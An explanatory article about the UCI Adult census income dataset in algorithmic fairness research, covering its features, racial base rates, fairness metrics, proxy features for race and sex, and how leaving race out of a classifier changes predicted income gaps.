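# Race and its proxies in income prediction on the UCI Adult census dataset

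## The Adult dataset and why fairness research uses it

The Adult dataset, also known as Census Income, is a public table of 48,842 records that Barry Becker extracted from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. Each row lists 14 features of one person, such as age, schooling and weekly hours of work, and a label for whether their income exceeded $50,000 a year. Researchers usually train a classifier, a program that finds patterns in labelled rows, and then test how well it predicts the label for rows outside its training data.

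Becker and Ronny Kohavi, both then at the computer company Silicon Graphics, donated the table in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets. Researchers first used it as a general test for learning algorithms. The table includes columns for race and sex, and over the following decades it became the most common test case in research on algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated predictions treat social groups differently and what developers can do about it.

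### What a row contains

According to the dataset's official page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), Becker kept people older than 16 who had an adjusted gross income above $100, some weekly hours of work and a survey weight above 1. Adult is therefore a sample of people with jobs and incomes. The table below lists the features, with numerical ranges from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) by Le Quy, Roy and colleagues.

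| Feature | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| age | Age in years | 17 to 90 |
| workclass | Type of employment | Private employer; self-employed, incorporated or not; federal, state or local government; without pay; never worked |
| fnlwgt | Survey weight | Whole number |
| education | Highest level of schooling | Preschool; 1st–4th, 5th–6th, 7th–8th, 9th, 10th, 11th and 12th grade; high-school graduate; some college; vocational or academic associate degree; bachelor's; master's; professional school; doctorate |
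| education-num | The same level as a number | 1 to 16 |
| marital-status | Marital status | Seven values, among them married, divorced, widowed and never married |
| occupation | Broad type of job | 14 values, from executive and managerial work to private household service |
| relationship | Place in the family or household | Husband, wife, own child, other relative, not in family, unmarried |
| race | Race | White, Black, Asian-Pacific Islander, American Indian-Eskimo, Other |
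| sex | Sex | Female, male |
| capital-gain | Gains from selling assets | 0 to 99,999 |
| capital-loss | Losses from selling assets | 0 to 4,356 |
| hours-per-week | Weekly hours of work | 1 to 99 |
| native-country | Country of origin | 41 values: the United States, Mexico, the Philippines, Germany, Canada, India, Cuba, Jamaica, China and 32 others |

The two education columns record the same information in different forms. The country column includes the unexplained values "South" and "Hong", and the misspelling "Holand-Netherlands" has gone uncorrected for thirty years. Le Quy and colleagues count 3,620 records, or 7.41%, that lack a work class, an occupation or a country. Many researchers delete these records, which leaves 45,222.

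Most fairness papers also drop fnlwgt, short for "final weight". The Census Bureau interviews only a sample of households, so it gives each record a weight to scale the sample up to the country. It adjusts these weights until the weighted totals match independent estimates of the US civilian population. Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, a copy of the documentation, explains the procedure. The weight is not a fact about someone's work or schooling that an employer or lender could know. Le Quy and colleagues discard it, following a practice that goes back to the first fairness papers on Adult.

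Race and sex are protected attributes, meaning personal characteristics on which discrimination law restricts decisions. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compared eight legal sources, from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to US lending rules, and found race or racial origin in all eight. Adult also records age and national origin, which appear in several of the same sources, and marital status, which US lending law protects. A developer who removes only race and sex from Adult still gives the model three columns that a US lender would have to handle with care.

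The remaining columns can also act as proxies, which are features or sets of features that can stand in for a protected attribute. The clearest example in Adult is a proxy for sex, since anyone whose relationship value is "husband" is almost certainly a man. *Proxy Fairness* (2018) notes this problem in its own classifiers, which kept the husband and wife categories after the gender column was removed. For race, the usual example is zip code, because segregated housing links where people live to their race. Adult contains no addresses, so any proxy for race has to come from the work, family and origin columns.

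### Race shares and base rates

About 85% of the records are White, about 10% are Black, and the other three categories total about 5%. Hispanic origin has no category of its own. Because the smaller groups have so few records, researchers usually merge everyone who is not White into a single "non-white" group. Le Quy and colleagues report this practice and follow it themselves.

The groups differ in income before anyone trains a model. The share of a group that has the outcome, here an income above $50,000, is its base rate. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, gives the following figures:

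| Group | Share of records | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 85.5% | 25.4% |
| Non-white | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| Men | 66.8% | 30.4% |
| Women | 33.2% | 10.9% |

The difference between men and women, 19.5 percentage points, is almost twice the difference between white and non-white people, 10.1 points.

The second of those gaps is smaller partly because the coding merges all non-white groups. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which traced the dataset back to its census source, places $50,000 at the 88th percentile of Black incomes in 1994. That implies a Black base rate of about 12%, well under the merged group's 15.3%. If Black people are about 10% of the records and 12% of them earn above $50,000, then roughly 22% of the remaining non-white people must do so, which is not far from the white rate. The white/non-white coding therefore averages a large income gap for Black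 people with a gap that is, on the whole, small for the other non-white groups. When a paper reports a modest "race gap" on Adult, this coding may be part of the reason.

### Race-blind models and the basic measures

A race-blind model does not receive race as an input, so it must give the same prediction for two people who match on every feature except race. A race-aware model receives race when it predicts, so it can give them different predictions. Withholding a protected attribute from a model is called "fairness through unawareness".

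The two kinds of model differ in the information available when they make a prediction. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, define their "unaware" setting as one where the attribute is unavailable at that point. A developer may still hold the race column and use it for other purposes. For instance, *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) excludes race and sex from the inputs of its Adult models, then uses both columns to compare the results by group.

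Such comparisons mostly use three measures, and a made-up classifier shows how they differ. Suppose it scores 1,000 white and 1,000 non-white people with the base rates above, so that 254 of the white people and 153 of the non-white people are high earners. It predicts a high income for 200 of the white people, 152 of them correctly, and for 100 of the non-white people, 77 of them correctly.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share predicted to earn above $50,000. Here it is 20% minus 10%, or 10 points. The measure does not depend on whether the predictions are correct. A classifier that made no mistakes would still show a gap of 10.1 points on Adult, because that is the gap in the labels, and closing the gap would require some wrong predictions.

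The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies. The classifier identifies 152 of 254 in the white group, about 60%, and 77 of 153 in the non-white group, about 50%. The gap is again about 10 points, but here it means that the classifier is more likely to miss a non-white high earner than a white one. A perfect classifier would reduce this gap to zero.

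Calibration applies to models that output a probability. If a model is calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a score of 30% have the outcome, and fairness work requires this to hold within each group. If 200 white people and 40 Black people receive a score of 30%, about 60 of the white people and 12 of the Black people should be high earners. If only 6 of the Black people were, the score would overstate their chance of being high earners while remaining accurate for the white people.

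It would be convenient if a good model could satisfy all three conditions. In general it cannot when base rates differ, as Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, explain in reviewing the earlier proofs. The reason is visible in the formula for precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Write b for a group's base rate, t for the share of its high earners whom the model identifies, and f for the share of its other members whom the model wrongly labels as high earners. Then

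precision = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b)).

If t is 60% and f is 6% in both groups, the error rates are equal, but precision is about 77% at the white base rate of 25.4% and about 64% at the non-white base rate of 15.3%. Positive predictions are less reliable for the non-white group only because b differs. The made-up classifier above has the opposite problem. Its positive predictions are about equally reliable for both groups (76% and 77%), but it misses a larger share of non-white high earners.

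The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received high-risk ratings at nearly twice the rate of white defendants who did not. The developer answered that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Grazioso and colleagues point out that both statements can be true, since the two groups reoffended at different rates. Adult also has unequal base rates for race and for sex, so researchers testing any method on it face the same choice between equal error rates and equally predictive scores.

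In practice, researchers tend to choose the first two measures or their relatives. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 studies of fairness in software and found demographic parity or a close relative in 25 and equal opportunity in 24. Their list of common measures does not include calibration. Papers also use the names of measures inconsistently. Simson and his co-authors use "equalized odds difference" for the gap between groups in the share of high earners correctly identified, which most others call equal opportunity. Le Quy and colleagues add a second gap, in the rate of false alarms, so their equalized odds figure can reach 2. Two papers can therefore correctly report different "equalized odds" figures for the same predictions on Adult.

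### From general test to fairness benchmark

None of this was at issue in 1996. The original notes, which survive in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, describe the task as a "hard domain with a nice number of records" and list the error rates of 16 learning algorithms. About 24% of the people in the dataset earn above $50,000, so a program that always predicts that a person doesn't is wrong that often. C4.5, a standard decision-tree method, had an error rate of 15.5%, compared with 21.4% for simple nearest-neighbour matching and just over 14% for the best algorithm. These results explain some of the dataset's early appeal. The features clearly improve predictions, no method is close to perfect, and the error rates vary enough to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

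The earliest fairness paper that Ding and colleagues found using Adult is from 2009, by Toon Calders and co-authors, who chose the dataset partly because it includes protected attributes. A slightly earlier paper by Dino Pedreschi and co-authors had used German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers that never became as popular. In 2013 Richard Zemel and co-authors published a method called learning fair representations, which re-encodes each person's data to satisfy demographic parity while otherwise preserving as much of the original as possible. The paper was widely cited and its method became a standard baseline, which spread the use of Adult. The software packages AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which collect fairness measures and correction methods, then included Adult among their few ready-made examples. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used Adult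 by 2021.

This research depended on Adult's race and sex columns, which few public datasets of the time had. Adult is also large enough to include more than 16,000 women and hundreds of Black high earners, whereas German Credit contains only 310 women, as Le Quy and colleagues report, and about 109 of them count as bad customers. Anyone can download the Adult file without an application, and its current licence permits any use with attribution. Its income gaps are large enough to give correction methods a visible disparity to reduce. The data also come from a professional survey, and Ding and colleagues, who otherwise criticize Adult severely, especially its $50,000 cutoff, consider the Census Bureau's care in collection and documentation a real strength.

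Eventually, the strongest reason to use Adult was that earlier papers had used it. Researchers need to compare a new method with older ones, which have published results on Adult, so they report results on Adult too.

That comparability is weaker than it looks, however, because papers use different numbers of records and different features. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* works with 46,033 records after cleaning, *Where to Intervene?* (2026) with 47,621, and Le Quy and colleagues with 45,222. The catalogue of fairness datasets in *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) lists Adult with 32,560 rows, one fewer than the original training portion alone. Papers also often fail to state which features they use. Simson and colleagues (2024) checked 262 prediction experiments on Adult and other datasets, and for half of them they either had to guess which features the researchers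 had used or could not tell at all.

### Use today, and the preference for sex over race

Adult remains at or near the top of every recent count. The 2024 study covers 142 fairness papers published up to 2021, of which 84 use Adult, 69 use COMPAS and 26 use German Credit. It also counts dataset uses in fairness papers from two large conferences in 2023. By then Ding and colleagues had released Folktables, a package of newer census data that includes ACSIncome, an income task meant to replace Adult. Folktables appeared 10 times in the 2023 sample and Adult 13 times. Adult's share of all dataset uses had fallen from 30% to 20%, so Folktables did take some of its share, although the 2023 sample is small.

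The pattern is the same in software engineering. Nepomuceno and Petrillo, who updated their search in September 2025, found Adult in 48 of the 95 studies they reviewed and German Credit, the second most common dataset, in 37. In 2026, Barach still introduced Adult as "the standard fairness benchmark" without further argument.

Popularity is poor evidence that a dataset is especially informative, and there is some evidence that Adult is not. Simson and colleagues combined the 44 datasets in their 2025 catalogue with different protected attributes to make 136 test scenarios. They ran seven fairness methods on all of them and used the results to pick a collection of 22 scenarios, none from Adult, across which the methods' behaviour varies as much as possible.

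Much of the work on Adult also has little to do with race. In *Fairness Testing*, Chen et al. (2022) surveyed research on detecting unfair behaviour in software and found that 89% of the papers considered sex or gender, 57% race or ethnicity, and 41% age. Those figures cover all datasets, but papers on Adult from 2026 also consider gender more often than race. *FairSplit* (2026) and *Where to Intervene?* both use gender as the only protected attribute in Adult. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), however, gives race equal standing with gender by treating Adult as two separate tasks, one for each attribute.

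Convenience probably explains much of the imbalance. Sex in Adult has two values, both with many records, and the income gap is larger for sex than for race. Race has five values, three of them rare. Most fairness methods accept only one protected attribute with two groups. The built-in corrections in AI Fairness 360 have the same limit, which *Where to Intervene?* gives as its reason for comparing only two groups. To study race with these methods, a researcher first has to merge groups or drop records, which isn't necessary for sex.

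Le Quy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of the statistical dependencies among columns, to Adult and found a direct link between sex and race. They took this as a sign that a classifier made fair with respect to sex would also become fair with respect to race. *Proxy Fairness* had already tested a similar idea. Its experiments removed both columns from the inputs and used the two sexes as substitute groups while trying to improve fairness among the five races, then did the reverse. The substitution helped a great deal on one fairness measure, which surprised the authors, but barely helped on equal opportunity. Results for sex on Adult are therefore a weak guide to race. The proxies also differ, since race has no counterpart to the husband and wife categories.

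## Which features reveal race and sex

Several columns in Adult offer partial clues to race, though none reveals it as plainly as "husband" and "wife" reveal sex. Researchers have measured the proxy capacity of these columns, meaning how well someone could recover a protected attribute from a feature or set of features. This differs from proxy use, which is how far a model's predictions depend on a proxy. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, take this distinction from the computer scientist Michael Tschantz and illustrate it with photographs of faces. A modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from such photographs, but a system that works with faces doesn't necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage.

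A researcher can measure a feature's capacity to reveal race or sex before training an income model, because that capacity depends only on the data. It can change with whose records are included. For example, an insurer's marketing may attract an unusual set of customers, and a feature that tracks race among them may not track it in the country as a whole. Whether a feature is used depends on the particular model, which may give little or no weight to a revealing feature that doesn't help to predict income.

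### Single features

Weerts and colleagues calculated the mutual information between race or sex and each of Adult's categorical features. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another. For a protected attribute A and a feature X,

I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A | X).

H(A) is the entropy of the attribute, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the share of group a. H(A | X) is the average entropy that remains once X is known. If the feature and the attribute are independent, H(A | X) equals H(A) and the result is zero.

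The paper's scores don't fit its description of a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two variables are interchangeable. The paper's own counts of sex by relationship give 0.272 in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce without rescaling. In nats, a feature's score cannot exceed the entropy of the attribute, which is about 0.635 for sex and 0.55 for race. Race has the lower maximum, despite its five categories, because 85% of the records are White, which leaves less uncertainty to remove. The percentages below are each score divided by its maximum.

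| Feature | Score for race | Share of uncertainty removed | Score for sex | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| native-country | 0.094 | 17% | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| relationship | 0.017 | 3% | 0.271 | 43% |
| marital-status | 0.012 | 2% | 0.112 | 18% |
| occupation | 0.012 | 2% | 0.099 | 16% |
| workclass | 0.007 | 1% | 0.013 | 2% |
| education | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.005 | 0.8% |

Relationship is a nearly perfect proxy for sex among husbands and wives, who make up 45% of the records, and a poor one for everyone else. Its score of 0.271, which might suggest a moderate proxy, does not show this difference. There is one woman among the 19,716 husbands and there are three men among the 2,331 wives. The other categories mix the sexes. For example, 47% of people "not in family" are women.

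The scores are much lower for race. In this dataset, knowing only a person's work class (such as federal employee) or only their education (such as a bachelor's degree) barely helps in guessing their race.

However, the education score is probably too low. Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, measured the same association using only the 46,447 White and Black records. For each numerical feature, they calculated the total variation distance between the two groups, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares at each value. The distance for education was 0.12, which means that 12% of one group would need a different level of schooling for the two distributions to match.

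The distance also determines how accurately someone can guess race from one feature. If they draw a person at random from equal numbers of Black and White workers, their best possible success rate is (1 + d)/2, where d is the distance for that feature.

| Feature | Distance by race | Best guess of race | Distance by sex | Best guess of sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hours-per-week | 0.122 | 56% | 0.182 | 59% |
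| education-num | 0.119 | 56% | 0.071 | 54% |
| age | 0.042 | 52% | 0.101 | 55% |
| capital-gain | 0.027 | 51% | 0.037 | 52% |
| capital-loss | 0.014 | 51% | 0.020 | 51% |

A distance of 0.119 between Black and White workers implies a mutual information of at least 0.0024 nats between race and education, more than twice the published 0.001. Even so, 56% is close to the 50% expected from chance. The figure for hours may slightly understate the true distance, because Zhou and Mareček grouped every feature except education into five levels.

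They treat any feature with a distance above 0.1 as a proxy that needs correction, so education and hours both count as proxies for race. Weerts and colleagues look for scores near the top of the scale and name only native-country as a candidate. The disagreement is mostly about how strong an association must be before a feature is called a proxy. A feature that predicts race poorly can still contribute to the racial income gap. For example, a difference in schooling can change a group's average income even if it is useless for identifying the race of individuals.

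### Rare values that reveal race

Native-country has the highest score for race, 0.094, but this mainly reflects how well the column separates Asian-Pacific Islanders, about 3% of the records, from everyone else. Only about 28% of Asian-Pacific Islanders in Adult have the United States as their country, compared with about 92% of White people and about 91% of Black people. The column therefore does very little to distinguish Black people from White people.

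Some of the rarer countries are exceptions. Of the 75 people from Haiti, 96.0% are Black, and of the 106 from Jamaica, 92.5% are. A model that receives the country column could treat "Haiti" as a synonym for "Black". Mutual information barely reflects this because it is an average over all 48,842 records, and these two countries account for only 181 of them. "Jamaica" has a mutual information of 0.004 with being Black. The relationship value "Unmarried" has a higher one, 0.009, because it covers 5,125 records, even though only 22.3% of the people in that category are Black.

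These figures come from Sharma (2026), *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, which proposes a test for such cases. The paper also uses artificial data to show the problem more generally. Sharma generated 10,000 records in which 20% of people belonged to a group and 1% had a rare value. As the rare value became more revealing, the estimated share of group members among people who had it rose from 26% to 92%, while its correlation with group membership rose only from 0.03 to 0.19.

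For each group, the proposed test therefore finds the share of people with each value of a feature who belong to that group. It compares the highest share, rather than the average, with a threshold T. Numerical features have too many values for this, so Sharma first divides them into ranges.

A single threshold for all groups would be unfair to small ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with a given value belongs to a group equal the group's overall odds multiplied by B, the strength of the evidence that the value provides. For a group that makes up half the population, a threshold of 95% requires evidence of strength 19. For a group with a 3% share it would require about 614, so almost nothing would count as a proxy for that group. Sharma fixes B instead and lets the threshold vary. If π is the group's share of the records, then

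T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19 and a Black share of π = 0.096, the prior odds of about 0.106 rise to about 2, which gives a threshold T of 0.668. Haiti and Jamaica pass easily. "Unmarried" falls far short because it raises the Black share from 9.6% to 22.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7 rather than 19. To avoid flagging values by chance, Sharma compares T with a cautious lower estimate of each rate and leaves out values with fewer than 30 records. The 30-record minimum excludes Laos, although all 23 people from Laos in Adult are Asian-Pacific Islanders.

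The table below shows the results for every group. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of each group that has one of the flagged values.

| Group | T | Flagged values, with the group's share of each | Share of the group covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.975 | Husband (100.0%) | 60% |
| Women | 0.904 | Wife (99.9%), private household service (94.2%) | about 15% |
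| White | 0.991 | None | 0% |
| Black | 0.668 | Haiti (96.0%), Jamaica (92.5%) | 4% |
| Asian-Pacific Islander | 0.379 | Vietnam (97.7%), China (97.5%), "South" (95.7%), Philippines (94.6%), Taiwan (93.8%), "Hong" (83.3%), Thailand (83.3%), India (82.1%), Japan (57.6%) | 58% |
| American Indian-Eskimo | 0.156 | None | 0% |
| Other | 0.137 | Ecuador (26.7%), Dominican Republic (20.4%) | 8% |

Every flagged value for race is a country. Sharma tested twelve features, and no level of education, type of employer, occupation or range of weekly hours passes for any racial group. (The shares also hint at what the unexplained country codes mean: "South" is probably South Korea, and "Hong" Hong Kong.)

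A single value identifies far more of some groups than others. "Husband" identifies most of the men, and native country identifies more than half of the Asian-Pacific Islanders. About 170 Black people come from the two countries that reveal their race, and no single value identifies the other 96%. "Unmarried" covers nearly a quarter of Black people, but more than three quarters of the people in that category aren't Black.

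The test flags Ecuador as a proxy for "Other", but guessing "Other" for a person from Ecuador would be wrong almost three times in four. The same strength of evidence makes for a less reliable guess when the group is small. For the smallest groups, a flag means that a value is far more common among members than among other people, but most people with that value may still not be members.

Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods, which include a way to alter flagged features so that a lender can keep them. A lender benefits from a test that flags few features, and this test lets the lender choose B. This calls for more caution about the threshold than about the shares, which anyone can check by counting rows in a public file. The result for Black records doesn't depend much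 on setting B to 19. At B = 3, which Sharma describes as the conventional level for evidence worth reporting, T would be about 24%, still slightly above the rate for "Unmarried".

### Combinations of features

A model uses several columns together, so a set of features can reveal a person's sex even if no single feature does. Weerts and colleagues call such a set a complex proxy and give the example of a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Having attended the school doesn't establish a person's sex, because it now has many female graduates, but having attended it and being over a certain age does. Sharma acknowledges that testing features one at a time can't detect a complex proxy.

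Features that score low on their own could still be strong in combination, because the odds formula multiplies the strengths of independent clues. Three independent clues, each as strong as "Unmarried", would have a combined strength of 2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7, or about 20, which is enough to pass at B = 19. Real features overlap, so their combined strength would be lower than this, and only a few people would match on all three.

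The usual method is to train a classifier to predict race from all the other columns. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, made this the basis of a general test for bias in data. Weerts and colleagues add that the classifier should be the same type as the model being checked for proxies. A linear classifier might miss a combination of features that a neural network would find.

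Always guessing "White" is right for about 85% of the people in Adult, so 85% accuracy can mean that the features reveal nothing about race. Feldman and colleagues instead use the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates within each group. Always guessing "White" makes no errors for White people and is wrong about everyone else, so its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Balanced accuracy is 100% minus the balanced error rate. Another common score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random member of a group a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 means chance.

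*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) uses newer census data and hospital records to test methods for inferring private attributes from trained models. In three of four settings, always guessing the most common value was more accurate than three of the published methods.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) trained three types of classifier to predict sex from the rest of Adult, without marital status, and the best reached an AUC of 0.94. It then removed all the protected attributes and every feature that correlated strongly with one, which left education, occupation, work class, weekly hours and the two capital columns. With these six features, the AUC was still about 0.80, but the accuracy was 75%, only eight points above the 67% from always guessing "male".

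The same researchers didn't try to predict race on Adult, and no one else seems to have published an AUC or a balanced accuracy for predicting race from all the other features. Single-feature results still set a floor, because a good classifier with every feature should do at least as well as a rule based on one of them. Sharma's results include several for yes-or-no features, where balanced accuracy and AUC are the same number. Knowing only whether a person's country is the United States gives 0.81 for identifying Asian-Pacific Islanders, and knowing only whether a person is "Unmarried" gives 0.57 for identifying Black people. A classifier with all the features would surely improve on 0.57, but by an unknown amount. It would probably not match the 0.80 that the six weaker features give for sex, since occupation, an obvious source of that result, has a mutual information of 0.099 with sex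 and only 0.012 with race.

Even the rule for Asian-Pacific Islanders is less revealing than 0.81 suggests, because it finds most of the group but also selects far more people outside it. About 5,000 people in Adult do not have the United States as their country, and only about 22% of them are Asian-Pacific Islanders. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists 857 records where the country is missing.

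*Dikaios* (2022), a paper about attacks on privacy, comes closest to a full test for race. The attacker tries to infer each person's race using only the output of an income model that never received race. On census data, one version of the attack had an accuracy of 60% and another 83%. The published error figures imply that about 88% of the records belonged to the larger racial group, so always guessing that group would have been more accurate than either attack. The same figures imply that the version with 60% accuracy had a balanced accuracy of roughly 63%. Because the model calculated its output from the features, the features must reveal at least that much about race in that dataset.

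*InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, 2021) instead pools the protected attributes and plots each feature by how well it predicts the outcome and how much it adds once the protected attributes are known. The second quantity, the "safety index", is the conditional mutual information I(Y; X | S), where Y is the income label, X the feature and S the set of protected attributes. To estimate it, Mukhopadhyay trains one classifier on S alone and another on S and X together, then compares their predicted probabilities. A feature that predicts income well but adds little beyond S is suspect, since most of its predictive value may come from acting as a proxy for S.

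With age, sex, race and marital status as the sensitive attributes (S) on Adult, the plot marks relationship as the risky feature and education, occupation, capital gains and capital losses as "admissible". A small decision tree using only the four admissible features reached 83.5% accuracy. Adding relationship didn't noticeably improve accuracy, which is a good practical argument for leaving it out.

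However, this finding is weak evidence about race. Sex and marital status almost determine whether a person is a husband or a wife, so relationship would add little beyond S whether or not S included race. A feature can also be labeled "admissible" without being independent of race. Education is admissible because it predicts income among people with the same protected attributes, which can be true even if Black and White workers have different levels of education.

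Mukhopadhyay also measures how strongly each tree's predictions depend on the protected attributes among people with the same admissible features. The score is 0.00042, practically zero, for the tree with four features and 0.195 for the tree with the relationship feature. The first result was inevitable, because a model that uses only those four features always gives the same prediction to people who match on all four, whatever their race or sex. The score would be zero even if differences in education produced a large racial gap in the predictions.

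### Why lending data reveal more

Adult is a mild case of proxies revealing race because it lacks surnames and addresses, which organisations most often use to estimate race. US law forbids lenders to use race as an input to consumer lending models, and many consumer-facing companies choose not to ask for it. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) explains that when these organisations need to check their decisions for racial bias, a popular solution is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which starts from the racial make-up of people with a given surname and updates it with the make-up of the place where the person lives. A Black worker born in the United States might live in a largely Black neighbourhood, so the missing address could be the fact that would most reveal their race.

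More precise location data would reveal more. Weerts and colleagues point out that some advertising technology can locate a phone to the nearest metre, which is enough to show visits to a place of worship. A combination of such visits could be a proxy for religion or ethnicity, even if nobody intended it to be.

Even the features in Adult can be more revealing in another population. Sharma applied the same test to 2018 census data from California, where "some other race" makes up 11.7% of the records, a much larger share than in Adult. Among people without a high-school diploma, the cautious estimate of that group's share was 29%. This narrowly passes at B = 3, where T is 28%, but would fall far short at B = 19. In Adult, no level of education passes for any racial group at B = 19.

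Lending data are harder to test for proxies than Adult, which has a race column. A lender that estimates its customers' race from surnames and addresses can't rely on those estimates to test whether address is a proxy, because the estimates already depend on address.

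## What a classifier does when race is left out

Race-blind models trained on Adult still predict high incomes more often for white people than for non-white people, even though most of the columns they use reveal little about race. This is partly because the groups differ in schooling and other features that predict income. A model may also use those features as a partial substitute for the missing race column. An invented population with a single feature makes it possible to tell these two effects apart.

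### An invented population

In a hypothetical town of 800 White and 200 Black workers, the only inputs available to a model are each worker's race and whether they have a degree.

| Group | Share with a degree | High-income rate with a degree | High-income rate without | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 50% | 20% | 32% |
| Black | 20% | 40% | 10% | 16% |

At each level of education, White workers are 10 percentage points more likely than Black workers to have a high income. A model that uses race can learn the rate for each of the four combinations of race and education. Its average scores are then 32% for White workers and 16% for Black workers, matching the true gap of 16 points.

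A race-blind model has to pool White and Black workers. Of the 360 people with degrees, 176 have high incomes (160 White and 16 Black), so everyone with a degree gets a score of 48.9%. Of the 640 people without degrees, 112 have high incomes, so they all get 17.5%. The average score is 30.1% for White workers and 23.8% for Black workers, because a larger share of White workers have degrees. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 6.3.

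The scores are now, on average, 7.8 points too high for Black workers and 1.9 points too low for White workers. These errors cancel out across the town because it has four times as many White workers. The model is also no longer calibrated within each group. Among people with a score of 48.9%, 50% of the White workers have high incomes but only 40% of the Black workers do. The effect on Black workers depends on what the score is for. A lender that wants customers with high incomes would approve more Black workers, while a charity that helps people with low scores would overlook some Black workers who need help.

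### The omitted-variable formula

A standard result from regression explains where the 6.3 points come from. In the invented town, the race-aware model can be written as

score = 0.10 + 0.30 × degree + 0.10 × White,

where "degree" and "White" are 1 for people who have the characteristic and 0 for everyone else. If β is the coefficient of the feature and γ is the coefficient of race, then leaving out race changes the feature's coefficient to

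b = β + γδ.

Here δ is the slope of race on the feature, or how much more likely people with the feature are to be White. In the town, 88.9% of people with degrees are White, compared with 75% of people without, so δ is 0.139. The race-blind coefficient is 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.139 = 0.314, which matches the difference between the two race-blind scores, 48.9% and 17.5%. The coefficient on the degree includes a small part of the advantage of being White, because people with degrees are more often White.

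The gap between the groups' average scores is this coefficient multiplied by d, the 20-point difference in the share with degrees. It has two parts:

race-blind gap = βd + γR².

R² is the share of the variation in race that the features account for, from 0 if they don't help predict race to 1 if they predict it perfectly. With one feature it equals δ × d, which is about 0.028 here. Of the 6.3-point gap, 6 points come from the difference in education, weighted by the coefficient education has when race is included. The other 0.3 points come from the degree acting as a proxy for race. The race-aware gap is βd + γ, so leaving out race removes γ(1 − R²), or about 9.7 points. With several features, βd becomes a sum over all of them, and R² comes from using them together to predict race. The formula is exact for linear regression and a rough guide for other models.

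Stronger proxies bring back more of the race effect. Suppose the town's records also include each worker's neighbourhood, which has no influence on income but raises R² to 50%. A race-blind model would give weight to the neighbourhood because it helps identify White workers. The gap would be 6 + 0.10 × 50, or 11 points, so removing race would have removed only half of its effect.

Under the formula, removing race can also widen a gap. If Black workers were slightly more likely than White workers with the same education to have high incomes, γ would be negative. A race-aware model would then raise Black workers' scores, and a race-blind model would mostly lose that correction.

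According to *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017), leaving out a protected attribute makes the predictions independent of it among people with the same features. Demographic parity is a stronger condition, which requires the predictions to be independent of the attribute overall. The paper's example is a search engine that showed more advertisements mentioning arrest records next to first names common among people of African descent. The system was not given information about race, but it had learned from users' clicks which advertisements to show with which names.

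### From scores to decisions

Fairness papers on Adult usually compare yes-or-no predictions rather than average scores, and removing race can affect the two very differently. The table shows the demographic parity gap in the invented town when a model predicts a high income for everyone whose score reaches a cutoff.

| Cutoff | Race-aware gap | Race-blind gap |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 20 points | 20 points |
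| 45% | 40 points | 20 points |
| 49% | 40 points | 0 points |

At a cutoff of 35%, both models select everyone with a degree, so leaving out race changes nothing. At 45%, the race-aware model selects only the White workers with degrees, while the race-blind model also selects the 40 Black workers with degrees. The equal opportunity gap falls from 62.5 points to 12.5. Accuracy falls only slightly, from 71.2% to 70.4%, because 16 of those 40 workers have high incomes. At 49%, the race-blind model selects nobody, which closes the gap but makes the predictions useless.

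Large changes in the gap with little loss of accuracy also occur in real data. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, show why they are especially likely with logistic regression, a common model that adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. A protected attribute shifts the total by the same amount for everyone, but this changes the probability most near 50%, where the cutoff usually lies. A weight that raises a probability from 90% to 95% would raise one of 50% to 68%.

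In one example, two models predict incomes above $50,000 using newer census data from New York. One receives education and sex, and the other receives only education. The first predicted a high income for men with at least an associate's degree and women with at least a master's degree. The second had to use the same cutoff for both, and its accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 70.0% for the first.

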